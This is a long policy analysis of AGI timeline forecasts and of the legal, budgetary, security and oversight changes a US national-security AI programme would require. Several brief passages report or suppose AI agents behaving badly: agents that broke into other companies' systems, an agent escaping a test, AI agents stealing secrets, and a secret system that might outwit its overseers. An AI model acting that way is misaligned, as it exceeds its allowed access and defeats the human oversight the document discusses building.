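Forecasts of AGI vary by decades, partly because forecasters answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, assuming this happened, in what year it would. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

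The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The expert forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), although combining medians from two questions gives only an approximate figure. People often quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that year would be later.

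In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the questions asked instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view on which a government could base a plan.

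Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and see how accurate they were. Its users are self-selected and probably more interested in AI than most people. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first "general AI system", from about 1,900 forecasters, was October 2032. A single system must hold a two-hour conversation that judges cannot distinguish from a human's, answer expert questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car with a robot. The median for "weakly general AI", which only has to pass easier tests such as school mathematics and an old video game, was August 2028. Both sets of tests are much less demanding than outperforming top professionals in every desk job.

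The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The scenario was never the group's median forecast, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said his own estimate for AGI was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead calculated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months.

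The labs mostly publish targets. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it reached an earlier goal in September, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic told the White House in 2025 to expect "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. These companies see results that outsiders don't, but they also need to persuade investors that the next model will be worth its cost.

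| Forecaster | Who answered | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| AI Futures Project | Its lead forecaster | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 volunteers | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
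| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | Most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | The same researchers | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

### How large the gap is

CBO's current projections end in 2036. The expert panel's median forecast is for AGI to arrive 14 years later, so CBO's economists could reasonably leave it out if they accepted that forecast. The Metaculus forecast is for AGI to arrive about four years before the projections end. If OpenAI met its target, AI would be doing AI research for the last eight years of the projections. Official plans therefore lag the labs by far more than they lag the typical expert. Critics who say that "experts" expect faster progress than governments do have usually chosen experts at the early end of the range.

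However, the Yale scenario suggests that people who expect no AGI for decades may still expect AI to raise productivity noticeably before then. CBO's 0.1 points looks low compared with such forecasts. AEI, a Washington think tank, mentions a larger boost from AI as one way the budget could turn out better than CBO projects.

Recent benchmark results also suggest that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress, according to the institute's separate 2026 report on AI research. Researchers have sharply revised their forecasts before. AI Impacts' median estimate for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 a year later, so an official who relied on the 2022 figure would soon have been using an outdated forecast.

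However, benchmarks are easier than jobs because their designers must be able to mark the answers, so they leave out much of what makes work difficult, such as deciding what the client wants. A panellist could underestimate AI progress on every benchmark and still be right about when AI will outperform top professionals in all desk jobs. The benchmark record is a good reason to move the median forecast earlier, but nobody knows by how much.

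A median is also the wrong number for some plans. Budget forecasters need a central estimate because tax revenue depends on what most probably happens, but defence planners also prepare for unlikely events that would do enough harm. The United States pays for early-warning satellites even though a nuclear attack is unlikely. Similarly, even a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 might justify secure data centres or an emergency plan, so the Pentagon could accept the panel's median and still prepare too little.

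### What officials themselves expect

No published survey appears to have asked the officials who write budgets and defence plans when they expect AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes policy researchers, but they do not speak for finance or defence ministries. AI Impacts surveyed researchers, and Metaculus does not sort its forecasters by profession.

The claim that officials expect slow AI progress rests on their documents, which are weak evidence of what they believe. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable AI was likely to arrive during Trump's second term. None of the Biden administration's economic forecasts had assumed this. Officials can privately expect rapid change but be unable to put it in a budget, because they need other departments and legislators to agree.

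Officials may also lack information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues point out that much of the best evidence about automated AI research stays inside companies. They warn that automating this research could speed up AI progress with little notice and leave the government unprepared. They are less sure that it will. They find good evidence of progress towards full automation, but not of how much faster AI would then improve.

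### Twenty-two months

Governments can also fall behind because they set budgets far in advance, even when officials expect fast progress. Suppose that in December 2026 an American agency identifies a need, such as a team to test models that work without supervision for weeks. Agencies have already sent the White House their requests for the 2028 fiscal year, which begins in October 2027. The agency has to include the team in its 2029 request instead, so the money becomes available in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months after the agency identified the need.

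The Pentagon's AI committee has nearly the same problem. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the law requires the president to send Congress the 2028 budget by the first Monday in February, which is the next day. Any new need the report identifies will probably have to wait for the following budget, as will most recommendations from the Super Intelligence Force, whose report is due 11 days later.

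One way to estimate AI's progress over 22 months is by the length of the tasks it can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this length at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

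If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(22/*d*) while the agency waits. With a doubling time of four months, roughly the figure Anthropic uses for recent models, tasks become about 45 times as long. With seven months, which is close to METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, they become about nine times as long. Fist and colleagues use seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity, which would mean an increase of about 21 times. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, which would mean about 185 times.

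If the best models could manage 16-hour tasks in December 2026 and that length doubled every four months, models could do tasks of about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks, by October 2028. If it doubled every seven months, they could do tasks of about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The agency might need different staff and tests in each case. In both cases, the team it described in December 2026 would be designed for models that companies had long since replaced.

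The measure has serious limits. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs, and it can reach 80% success only on much shorter tasks. METR's tasks come mainly from software and related technical work, and can usually be scored by a computer or by clear rules. Real projects involve colleagues, changing instructions and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. METR says it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks, so most of the range in this example lies beyond what anyone has tested. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

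A model that can complete tasks 45 times as long is not necessarily 45 times as useful or dangerous. A programmer who can work alone for four months is worth more than one who can work alone for two days, but not 45 times as much. The trend toward longer tasks has lasted since 2019, but it may slow if electricity, chips or money run short.

The 22 months are approximate too. The wait could be longer, because Congress often fails to pass a budget on time and extends the old one, which usually prevents agencies from starting new programmes. It can also be much shorter, because agencies can move some money between existing programmes and Congress can act quickly, as it did in March 2020 when it funded its response to Covid within weeks. The example describes a need that nobody treats as an emergency.

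### The case for official caution

A baseline is useful because people who disagree about policy can all accept it. Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office's baseline to measure what a tax cut or a new benefit would cost. If the agency assumed an AI boom that half of Congress considered unrealistic, every estimate based on it would be open to dispute over AI. British law goes further by requiring the Office for Budget Responsibility to judge whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal target, so the office has to produce one precise forecast of very uncertain outcomes.

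Optimistic forecasts also carry a fiscal risk, because a government that spends the expected gains in advance still owes the money if the growth does not come. By CSIS's figures, a change of 0.1 points in annual productivity growth alters federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years, so CBO's AI assumption already changes its deficit projection by roughly that much. At the same rate, the 1.2-point difference between CBO's growth forecast and the administration's would change deficits by about $3.6 trillion, if all of it came from productivity.

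Even if AI raised growth, the gain to the budget might be smaller than it looks. Dynan and colleagues tested a scenario in which AI adds 0.5 points a year to total factor productivity growth for 30 years. By the end, output is about 16% higher than CBO projects, and federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP. But higher tax revenue accounts for only about 2 of those 39 points. About 30 come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because existing pensions rise with prices rather than wages, and voters might not accept that slower growth in spending. In a more extreme scenario, economic growth is faster still, but unemployment rises by two points, many people leave the workforce and owners of capital receive all the extra income. The researchers decline to give either scenario a probability and recommend policies that would work reasonably well in several scenarios.

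This is a good argument against putting AGI in the baseline, but not against preparing for it elsewhere. The OBR publishes alternatives to its central forecast and considers them just as important. It has calculated that by 2030–31, annual borrowing could be about £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher, or about £40 billion higher if growth were half a point lower. A finance ministry can base its budget on the cautious figure and still work out what it would do if productivity grew faster.

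Some governments may be planning for AGI in secret. Publishing a study of how the United States would respond if China reached AGI first would reveal American weaknesses and what US intelligence agencies know. The NSA already keeps its benchmark for dangerous cyber capability classified. The absence of a published AGI plan is therefore weak evidence that no plan exists.

Secrecy cannot excuse every gap between official plans and expert forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office does not build its public baseline on a classified scenario, and a hospital or power company cannot prepare for a danger that officials have discussed only among themselves. Congress still has to approve any new money for a secret plan, and most members will know only what companies and agencies have made public about AI.

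## What a national-security programme would have to change

A national-security programme for AI would need money from Congress, legal power over the labs, protection against foreign intelligence services, officials who understand the models, and people outside the programme who could check it. How much would have to change depends on whether the state wants to be a customer, a supervisor or an owner.

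### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the act still in force. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III lets him expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements among private firms.

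A Title I order could put the Pentagon first in line for computing capacity, but it is much less clear that it could make a lab change its product. Federal regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if it doesn't sell the item or the buyer won't meet its usual terms, and Anthropic could argue that it doesn't sell Claude without limits on surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and that he cannot meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions fit advanced chips better than a model, which a company can copy at almost no cost.

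The act also does not let the government take a lab's model weights. The original 1950 version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president who wanted to own a frontier model would have to buy it or ask Congress for a new law.

The act may be more useful for getting information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under it that required labs to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump rescinded the order, but a later president could issue a similar one without new legislation if the act were still in force.

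That isn't certain, because most of the act's powers have an expiry date. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them twice, the second time to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap budget that became law in early September, moved the date to 11 December. So in the first days of December, the president's main tool for directing private industry was due to expire in about a week.

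Congress will probably extend the act again. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would keep it in force until 2031, and *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill, 2026) would add the same extension to the annual defence bill. The committee's bill would also restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. That limit may not restrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

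Recent uses of the act show how broadly its purpose can be read. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that Republicans created in 2025. The administration has promised $42 million of it to a gas pipeline, up to $425 million to coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million to a coal export terminal in California. It announced several of the projects alongside Republicans in close election races. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. If a coal terminal counts as national defence, almost anything a frontier lab does could count too. This breadth makes the act convenient for an AI programme, but also makes it easier for a president to reward the labs he likes.

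### Why AI research is not "born secret"

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

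The act does little for AI because it works through patent applications. Labs keep their weights and training methods as trade secrets, so most of what a government would want to hide never reaches the patent office.

Nuclear secrecy is far broader than ordinary classification. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never dealt with the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under the classification rules that President Obama issued in 2009, other information becomes secret only if an official decides to classify it and the government owns, produces or controls it. Officials can therefore classify their own tests of Claude but not a paper that Anthropic's staff write with the company's money.

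Congress could pass an Atomic Energy Act for AI, but it would struggle to define what the law covers. Knowing how to shape plutonium has few peaceful uses, whereas the methods that improve a model's hacking also improve its translation and bookkeeping. Under such a law, an engineer who found a better way to train models might need permission to tell a colleague. Thousands of papers are already public, and American law cannot classify what Chinese labs publish.

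Such a law might not survive in court either. In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with the First Amendment. A law covering AI research would restrict much more speech than that rule does.

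A government that owned its AI programme would have the least need for such a law, because it could classify its own work under the existing rules. It would need new powers mainly to silence private researchers working on the same problems. A government that buys AI from companies can write secrecy into its contracts. One that supervises the companies might want a narrow power to delay publication of particular discoveries, such as those behind the encryption warning of December 2026, although in that case the companies told the government voluntarily.

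### Protecting the weights

A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights defined five security levels (SL), which most later discussions use. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services in their routine operations |
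| SL5 | The same services in their highest-priority operations |

RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand an attacker with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend. RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would take years of work and help from the national-security agencies.

Labs' public commitments fall short of that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists model-weight security among the elements they share. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard, roughly SL3 at best, that was meant to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

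Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. The 2025 version recommended about security level 2 (SL2) for a model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and about SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By Google's reasoning, OpenAI therefore has little more than a year to prepare its defences against foreign intelligence services.

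These are the companies' own targets and descriptions. Brundage and many co-authors (2026) warn that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. The available evidence gives reason for concern. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened it to approved partners. Anthropic had also revealed information about the model early through a badly configured website system, and had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. None of these incidents required a team of 1,000 experts, although no weights were stolen.

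The highest security levels would also make models harder to sell, because weights are safest on an isolated network with very few connections, and a commercial model has to answer hundreds of millions of people over the internet. *After Mythos*, a paper from the AI-policy think tank IAPS, recommends a small pilot project to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible for a model in use and what they would cost. Until someone runs it, any estimate of the cost of SL5 is mostly guesswork. IAPS also wants the NSA to offer labs and data centres voluntary help in detecting attacks.

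As a customer, the government needs to protect only the copies it runs on its own networks. As a supervisor, it could require every frontier lab to reach SL3 soon and SL4 later, although that would favour large labs that can afford it. As an owner, it would need SL5, because a declared state programme would become a top priority for foreign spies. IAPS puts China seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a theft might save a Chinese lab less than a year, which would be a large gain only if the stolen model could build a much better one.

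### Clearances and foreign researchers

Security clearances would change who could do the work. Only US citizens are eligible, with limited exceptions that do not extend to Top Secret information, and a Top Secret clearance normally takes months. A company also needs its own clearance, and Anthropic waited 18 months for one.

Labs rarely publish figures on their researchers' citizenship. The research group MacroPolo looked at people whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish citizenship, and many of these researchers have since become American citizens or work at universities rather than labs. Even so, a rule that admitted only citizens would probably exclude a large share of the people who know how to build frontier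 AI systems.

The Manhattan Project was more flexible about nationality. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Making such exceptions will bring in better scientists but will sometimes let in a spy.

If the government is only a customer, it can avoid most of the clearance problem by having a small cleared team install and maintain the model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. If it supervises the labs, it needs cleared people at each one who can receive warnings about threats. If it owns them, it would have to clear nearly everyone or divide the research so that uncleared staff never see the important parts, which would slow the research down.

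### Officials who understand the models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, including $5 million as its share of a two-year loan from a technology fund, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year (Anthropic earns that much in about 11 hours) to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns it, including testing Chinese models for hidden flaws and telling other agencies what new models can do.

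The Institute for Progress says an $84 million budget for CAISI would be on a par with those of similar organisations, and it used Britain's AI Security Institute as one of its comparisons for staffing. CAISI would get $850 million a year if the American government spent the same share of its budget on testing AI as the British government does, but that figure overstates the need because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. Still, Britain seems to have taken the job more seriously, even though most of the labs are American.

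The lack of staff has already had consequences. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release. Extra money for CAISI would have given the government more people who knew why access mattered, though it would not have settled who got access. CNAS (2025), another think tank, lists three abilities the government needs for AI: knowing what is happening, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents.

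Pay is a harder problem than headcount. The institute's cost estimate assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington. Benefits and other costs bring the total to about $350,000. The institute says senior researchers would have to earn more, which special hiring rules allow. Congress could also let the programme set salaries outside the normal scale. Bank regulators such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already do this, partly because banks would otherwise hire their best examiners.

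### Money that arrives in time

The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. The amount is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for a minimal CAISI, and the institute points out that officials prepared the request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. Even that increase has to wait, because the stopgap budget keeps most programmes at their 2026 level until 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

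The Pentagon faces stricter limits on stopgap money. It generally may not use the money to start programmes, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the law. The commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 wanted multiyear contracts with the labs, which the Pentagon could not have signed under this law without a specific exception. By the pre-election recess, the House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

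The government can provide small sums more quickly. CAISI's parent agency has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can move roughly 70% of it. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible part, leaving less for other work on measurement and standards. The government can also buy from the labs quickly, as the Pentagon did in 2025 through a type of agreement that avoids most procurement rules. But neither route would pay for a state laboratory, which would need tens of billions of dollars a year and therefore a decision by Congress.

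### Preparing without a crash programme

Many useful changes do not require the government to own anything. The July letter from lab employees, signed by more than 1,300 people, asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded with 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress. They are unsure how much automated research will speed up progress, so they looked for measures that would be worth having regardless.

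They set five conditions. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears
- avoid putting cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

A state AGI project would probably fail the third condition because of its cost, and perhaps the fifth because of the power it would give a president.

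The recommendations cover seven areas: transparency, government capacity, risk management, ways to verify agreements, society's resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. The first is for labs to publish voluntarily how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. The second is for Congress to require labs to disclose how they manage risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Institute for Progress points out that California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither state's law would have forced OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would have to report such an incident within 72 hours.

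The next three concern the executive branch. CAISI would get its $84 million, a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and staff stationed inside the labs. The Commerce Department would take the lead on frontier AI, and the NSA would advise on security. Intelligence agencies would collect more information about Chinese labs and help American labs catch spies, including AI agents that steal secrets.

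In 2026 the administration favoured intelligence officials instead, through the NSA's role in the June review and Clayton's position as chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The Commerce Department would be a more open supervisor than either, and companies can share information with it without entering a classified programme. But it also promotes American exports, so it has its own reason to go easy on the labs.

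If AI research became dangerously fast, Fist and colleagues would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. Labs that crossed one would get incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or new uses of existing AI. This is cheaper than nationalisation and less drastic than banning new data centres, which Fist and colleagues fear politicians might do in a panic. But officials or auditors would need access to a lab's internal work to tell whether it had crossed a threshold.

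### Examiners inside the labs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) addresses this problem with hazard levels and resident examiners, two ideas borrowed from the supervision of nuclear plants and banks.

With hazard levels, the rules are stricter where an accident could do more harm. The US Energy Department puts its nuclear facilities in the highest category if an accident could seriously harm people beyond the site, and in lower ones if the harm would stay within the site or close to the material. Labs already grade their own risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If officials set the levels instead, a company could not escape stricter rules by rating its own model as less dangerous.

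The levels are harder to set for AI. An inspector can weigh the plutonium in a building and calculate roughly how far it would spread. A model's abilities may become clear only after months of use and can change when someone connects it to new tools.

Resident examiners work at the place they supervise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at every operating U.S. nuclear power plant, and moves them after several years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Large banks also have permanent teams of federal examiners. Fees from the supervised companies pay for most of this. Funding an AI supervisor the same way would avoid much of CAISI's budget trouble. An examiner at a lab could notice that an agent had escaped from a test, rather than waiting for the company to report it.

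Examiners still need the power to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September 2026 have even less authority, since the companies invited them. A supervisor would need a law that let examiners enter a company, see its internal models and order it to stop a dangerous run.

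### Who could check a secret programme?

Congress is the main outside check on most defence secrets. The intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, while the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees oversee the Pentagon's most restricted projects, called special access programmes. If the defence secretary "waives" normal reporting for one of these programmes, he has to tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the four defence panels. If an AI programme were waived, those eight people would oversee a system that might be smarter than its operators, and most of them would have no technical advisers cleared for the programme.

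Congress once had a better oversight body in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers, its own expert staff and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" about nuclear work. The Defense Production Act also had a joint committee, as a witness told the House Financial Services Committee (2025), but it stopped work in 1977, the year Congress abolished the atomic one. A joint committee on AI could draw members from the commerce, defence and intelligence committees, none of which now covers the whole subject. But it might come to promote the programme it oversaw, as critics said the atomic committee did.

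Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress. They can hold security clearances, and employees can bring them classified complaints. But the defence secretary can block an investigation on national-security grounds as long as he tells Congress, and Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in the first week of his second term. A secret AI programme would need an inspector the president could remove only for misconduct, although the Supreme Court might not allow Congress to impose that limit.

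Courts can review only the claims and evidence that people bring to them, and secrecy could limit both. Anthropic won its case in California partly because Hegseth had made his threats in public and the company could produce Michael's emails. In a classified programme, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of court, and outsiders might not know enough to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them.

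The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside technical review for the NSA's benchmark. This seems the easiest improvement to make in a secret programme, and federal agencies already use a similar procedure to approve cloud services. Such a review would catch mistakes more reliably than it would catch abuse.

A government that only buys AI models needs little beyond normal contract oversight. If it supervises the labs, it needs an appeal process and published figures on how many models officials review or block. If it owned the most capable model, it would need inspectors and committees in place before it had a secret system that could outwit them.

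### Letting rival labs coordinate

Labs that agreed to slow down would face antitrust risk, but the DPA's voluntary agreements offer a way around it. A company that follows one has a defence against an antitrust claim. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials must supervise the meetings. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the power to make these agreements among the few that do not expire with the rest of the act.

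The Trump administration used the Defense Production Act in June 2026, after the war with Iran had run down American missile stocks. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that the Pentagon wanted defence companies to discuss shortages and bottlenecks together. The plan had taken nine months to develop, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. A leading AI lab makes about five frontier releases in nine months at the pace of 2026.

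An agreement for AI could cover stolen credentials, attempts to copy models or a common scale for rating jailbreaks, all of which resemble ordinary defence cooperation. A joint slowdown would be harder to justify under the act. The president would have to find that there was a direct threat to national defence, and a lab that refused to join could argue that the leaders were using the government to protect their position. Congress could give clearer permission in a law on frontier AI that included a time limit and required public reasons for each decision.

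A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, already protects companies that exchange information about attacks. Like most of the DPA, it was due to expire on 11 December.

A government that buys from AI labs does not need them to coordinate, and may lose out if coordination raises prices. A government that supervises the labs does need coordination if it wants several of them to slow down together. If a government owned the labs and merged them, it would no longer have rivals to coordinate, but it would first need the companies' consent or a new law.

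### The place of allies

The United States cannot build frontier AI alone, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The Defense Production Act makes some allowance for this dependence by counting companies in certain countries, including Canada, Britain and Australia, as domestic suppliers for Title III support.

Secrecy could still push allies away. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only after Congress amended the law in 1958. The export restrictions on Fable 5 treated British and Dutch users the same as Chinese ones, which suggests that officials had no ready way to exempt allies.

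The last of the 23 recommendations, according to the Institute for Progress, is that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research and on technology for verifying agreements. This modest cooperation could start now. For anything more secret, Washington could copy the exemption from many arms-export licences that it gave Australia and Britain in 2024. Each country with access is another place spies can steal from, so the exemption would have to depend on the partner's security. An American supervisor also has a commercial reason to include allies, because their companies may otherwise buy models that Washington cannot withdraw.

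### Would secrecy do more harm than good?

One objection is that secrecy would slow research on making AI safe. Outside scientists can study a problem only if they know it exists and can test a model that has it. As recently as 2020, OpenAI published details of how it built GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published how its models improved with more data and computing power. The Institute for Progress believes that returning to such openness would help researchers work on alignment and security while revealing little to China, since the leading labs in both countries probably understand the general science already.

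Supporters of a secret programme can reply that companies have already stopped publishing most of this, and that a government project would give its safety researchers access to every lab's best models and results, which no outsider has now. Both points have some merit, but a small team with security clearances is a poor substitute for thousands of critics. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which was meant to let officials with a warrant decode calls. The chip used an encryption method that the NSA had designed in secret. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.

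The best compromise is probably to protect weights, working exploits and a few specific breakthroughs, and publish most methods for testing and controlling models. Officials would often have to judge borderline cases. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful as a weapon.

The other objection is that researchers would leave. Many could earn more elsewhere, many want to publish, and many are not American citizens. Some object to military work, and in 2018 Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. Defenders of a state programme answer that the NSA and the nuclear laboratories have recruited excellent mathematicians and physicists for decades. Contractors run most of those laboratories, so salaries there can exceed the civil-service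 scale. Frontier labs already forbid staff to discuss much of their work, and some people would accept worse conditions to work on the most capable system in the world.

The answer on pay is convincing, because a government willing to spend $80 billion a year could afford the salaries, but it does not address citizenship. If Washington excluded researchers who could not get security clearance, other countries' labs could hire them, and China would like some of them to return. This is a serious problem for a state laboratory but a small one for supervision, because supervision leaves the researchers where they are.

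### The requirements compared

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing | What the change would cost | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over labs | The DPA, mostly due to lapse on 11 December 2026; export controls | Clear authority to stop a release or take over a model | Less freedom for companies; compensation if the state takes property | Customer: no. Supervisor: power to stop a release. Owner: power to buy or take over |
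| Secrecy law | Classification of government information; secrecy orders on patents | Any automatic secrecy for private AI research | Slower research and lawsuits over free speech | Customer: contract terms are enough. Supervisor: a narrow power to delay publication. Owner: only to silence private rivals |
| Security of weights | Labs' own standards, about SL3 at best | Independent checks; protection against determined states | Unknown for SL5, and harder to combine with public use | Customer: for its own copies. Supervisor: SL3, then SL4. Owner: SL5 |
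| Clearances | Small cleared teams at some labs | A way to use foreign researchers on secret work | Months of delay, fewer researchers and some risk of spies | Customer: a few staff. Supervisor: some at each lab. Owner: nearly everyone |
| Expertise | CAISI, with about $15 million | Staff and competitive pay | At least $84 million a year | Customer: some. Supervisor: yes. Owner: far more |
| Budget | Quick contracts and limited transfers | Fast money for large new programmes | Less control by Congress, or less money for other work | Customer: rarely. Supervisor: modest sums. Owner: tens of billions of dollars a year |
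| Oversight | Committees, inspectors general and courts | Technical staff, a joint committee and protected inspectors | Time, and more people who know the secrets | Customer: normal contract checks. Supervisor: appeals and public figures. Owner: all of it, in advance |
| Antitrust protection | DPA voluntary agreements | Clear permission for a joint slowdown | Risk of a cartel | Customer: no. Supervisor: yes. Owner: only until the labs merge |
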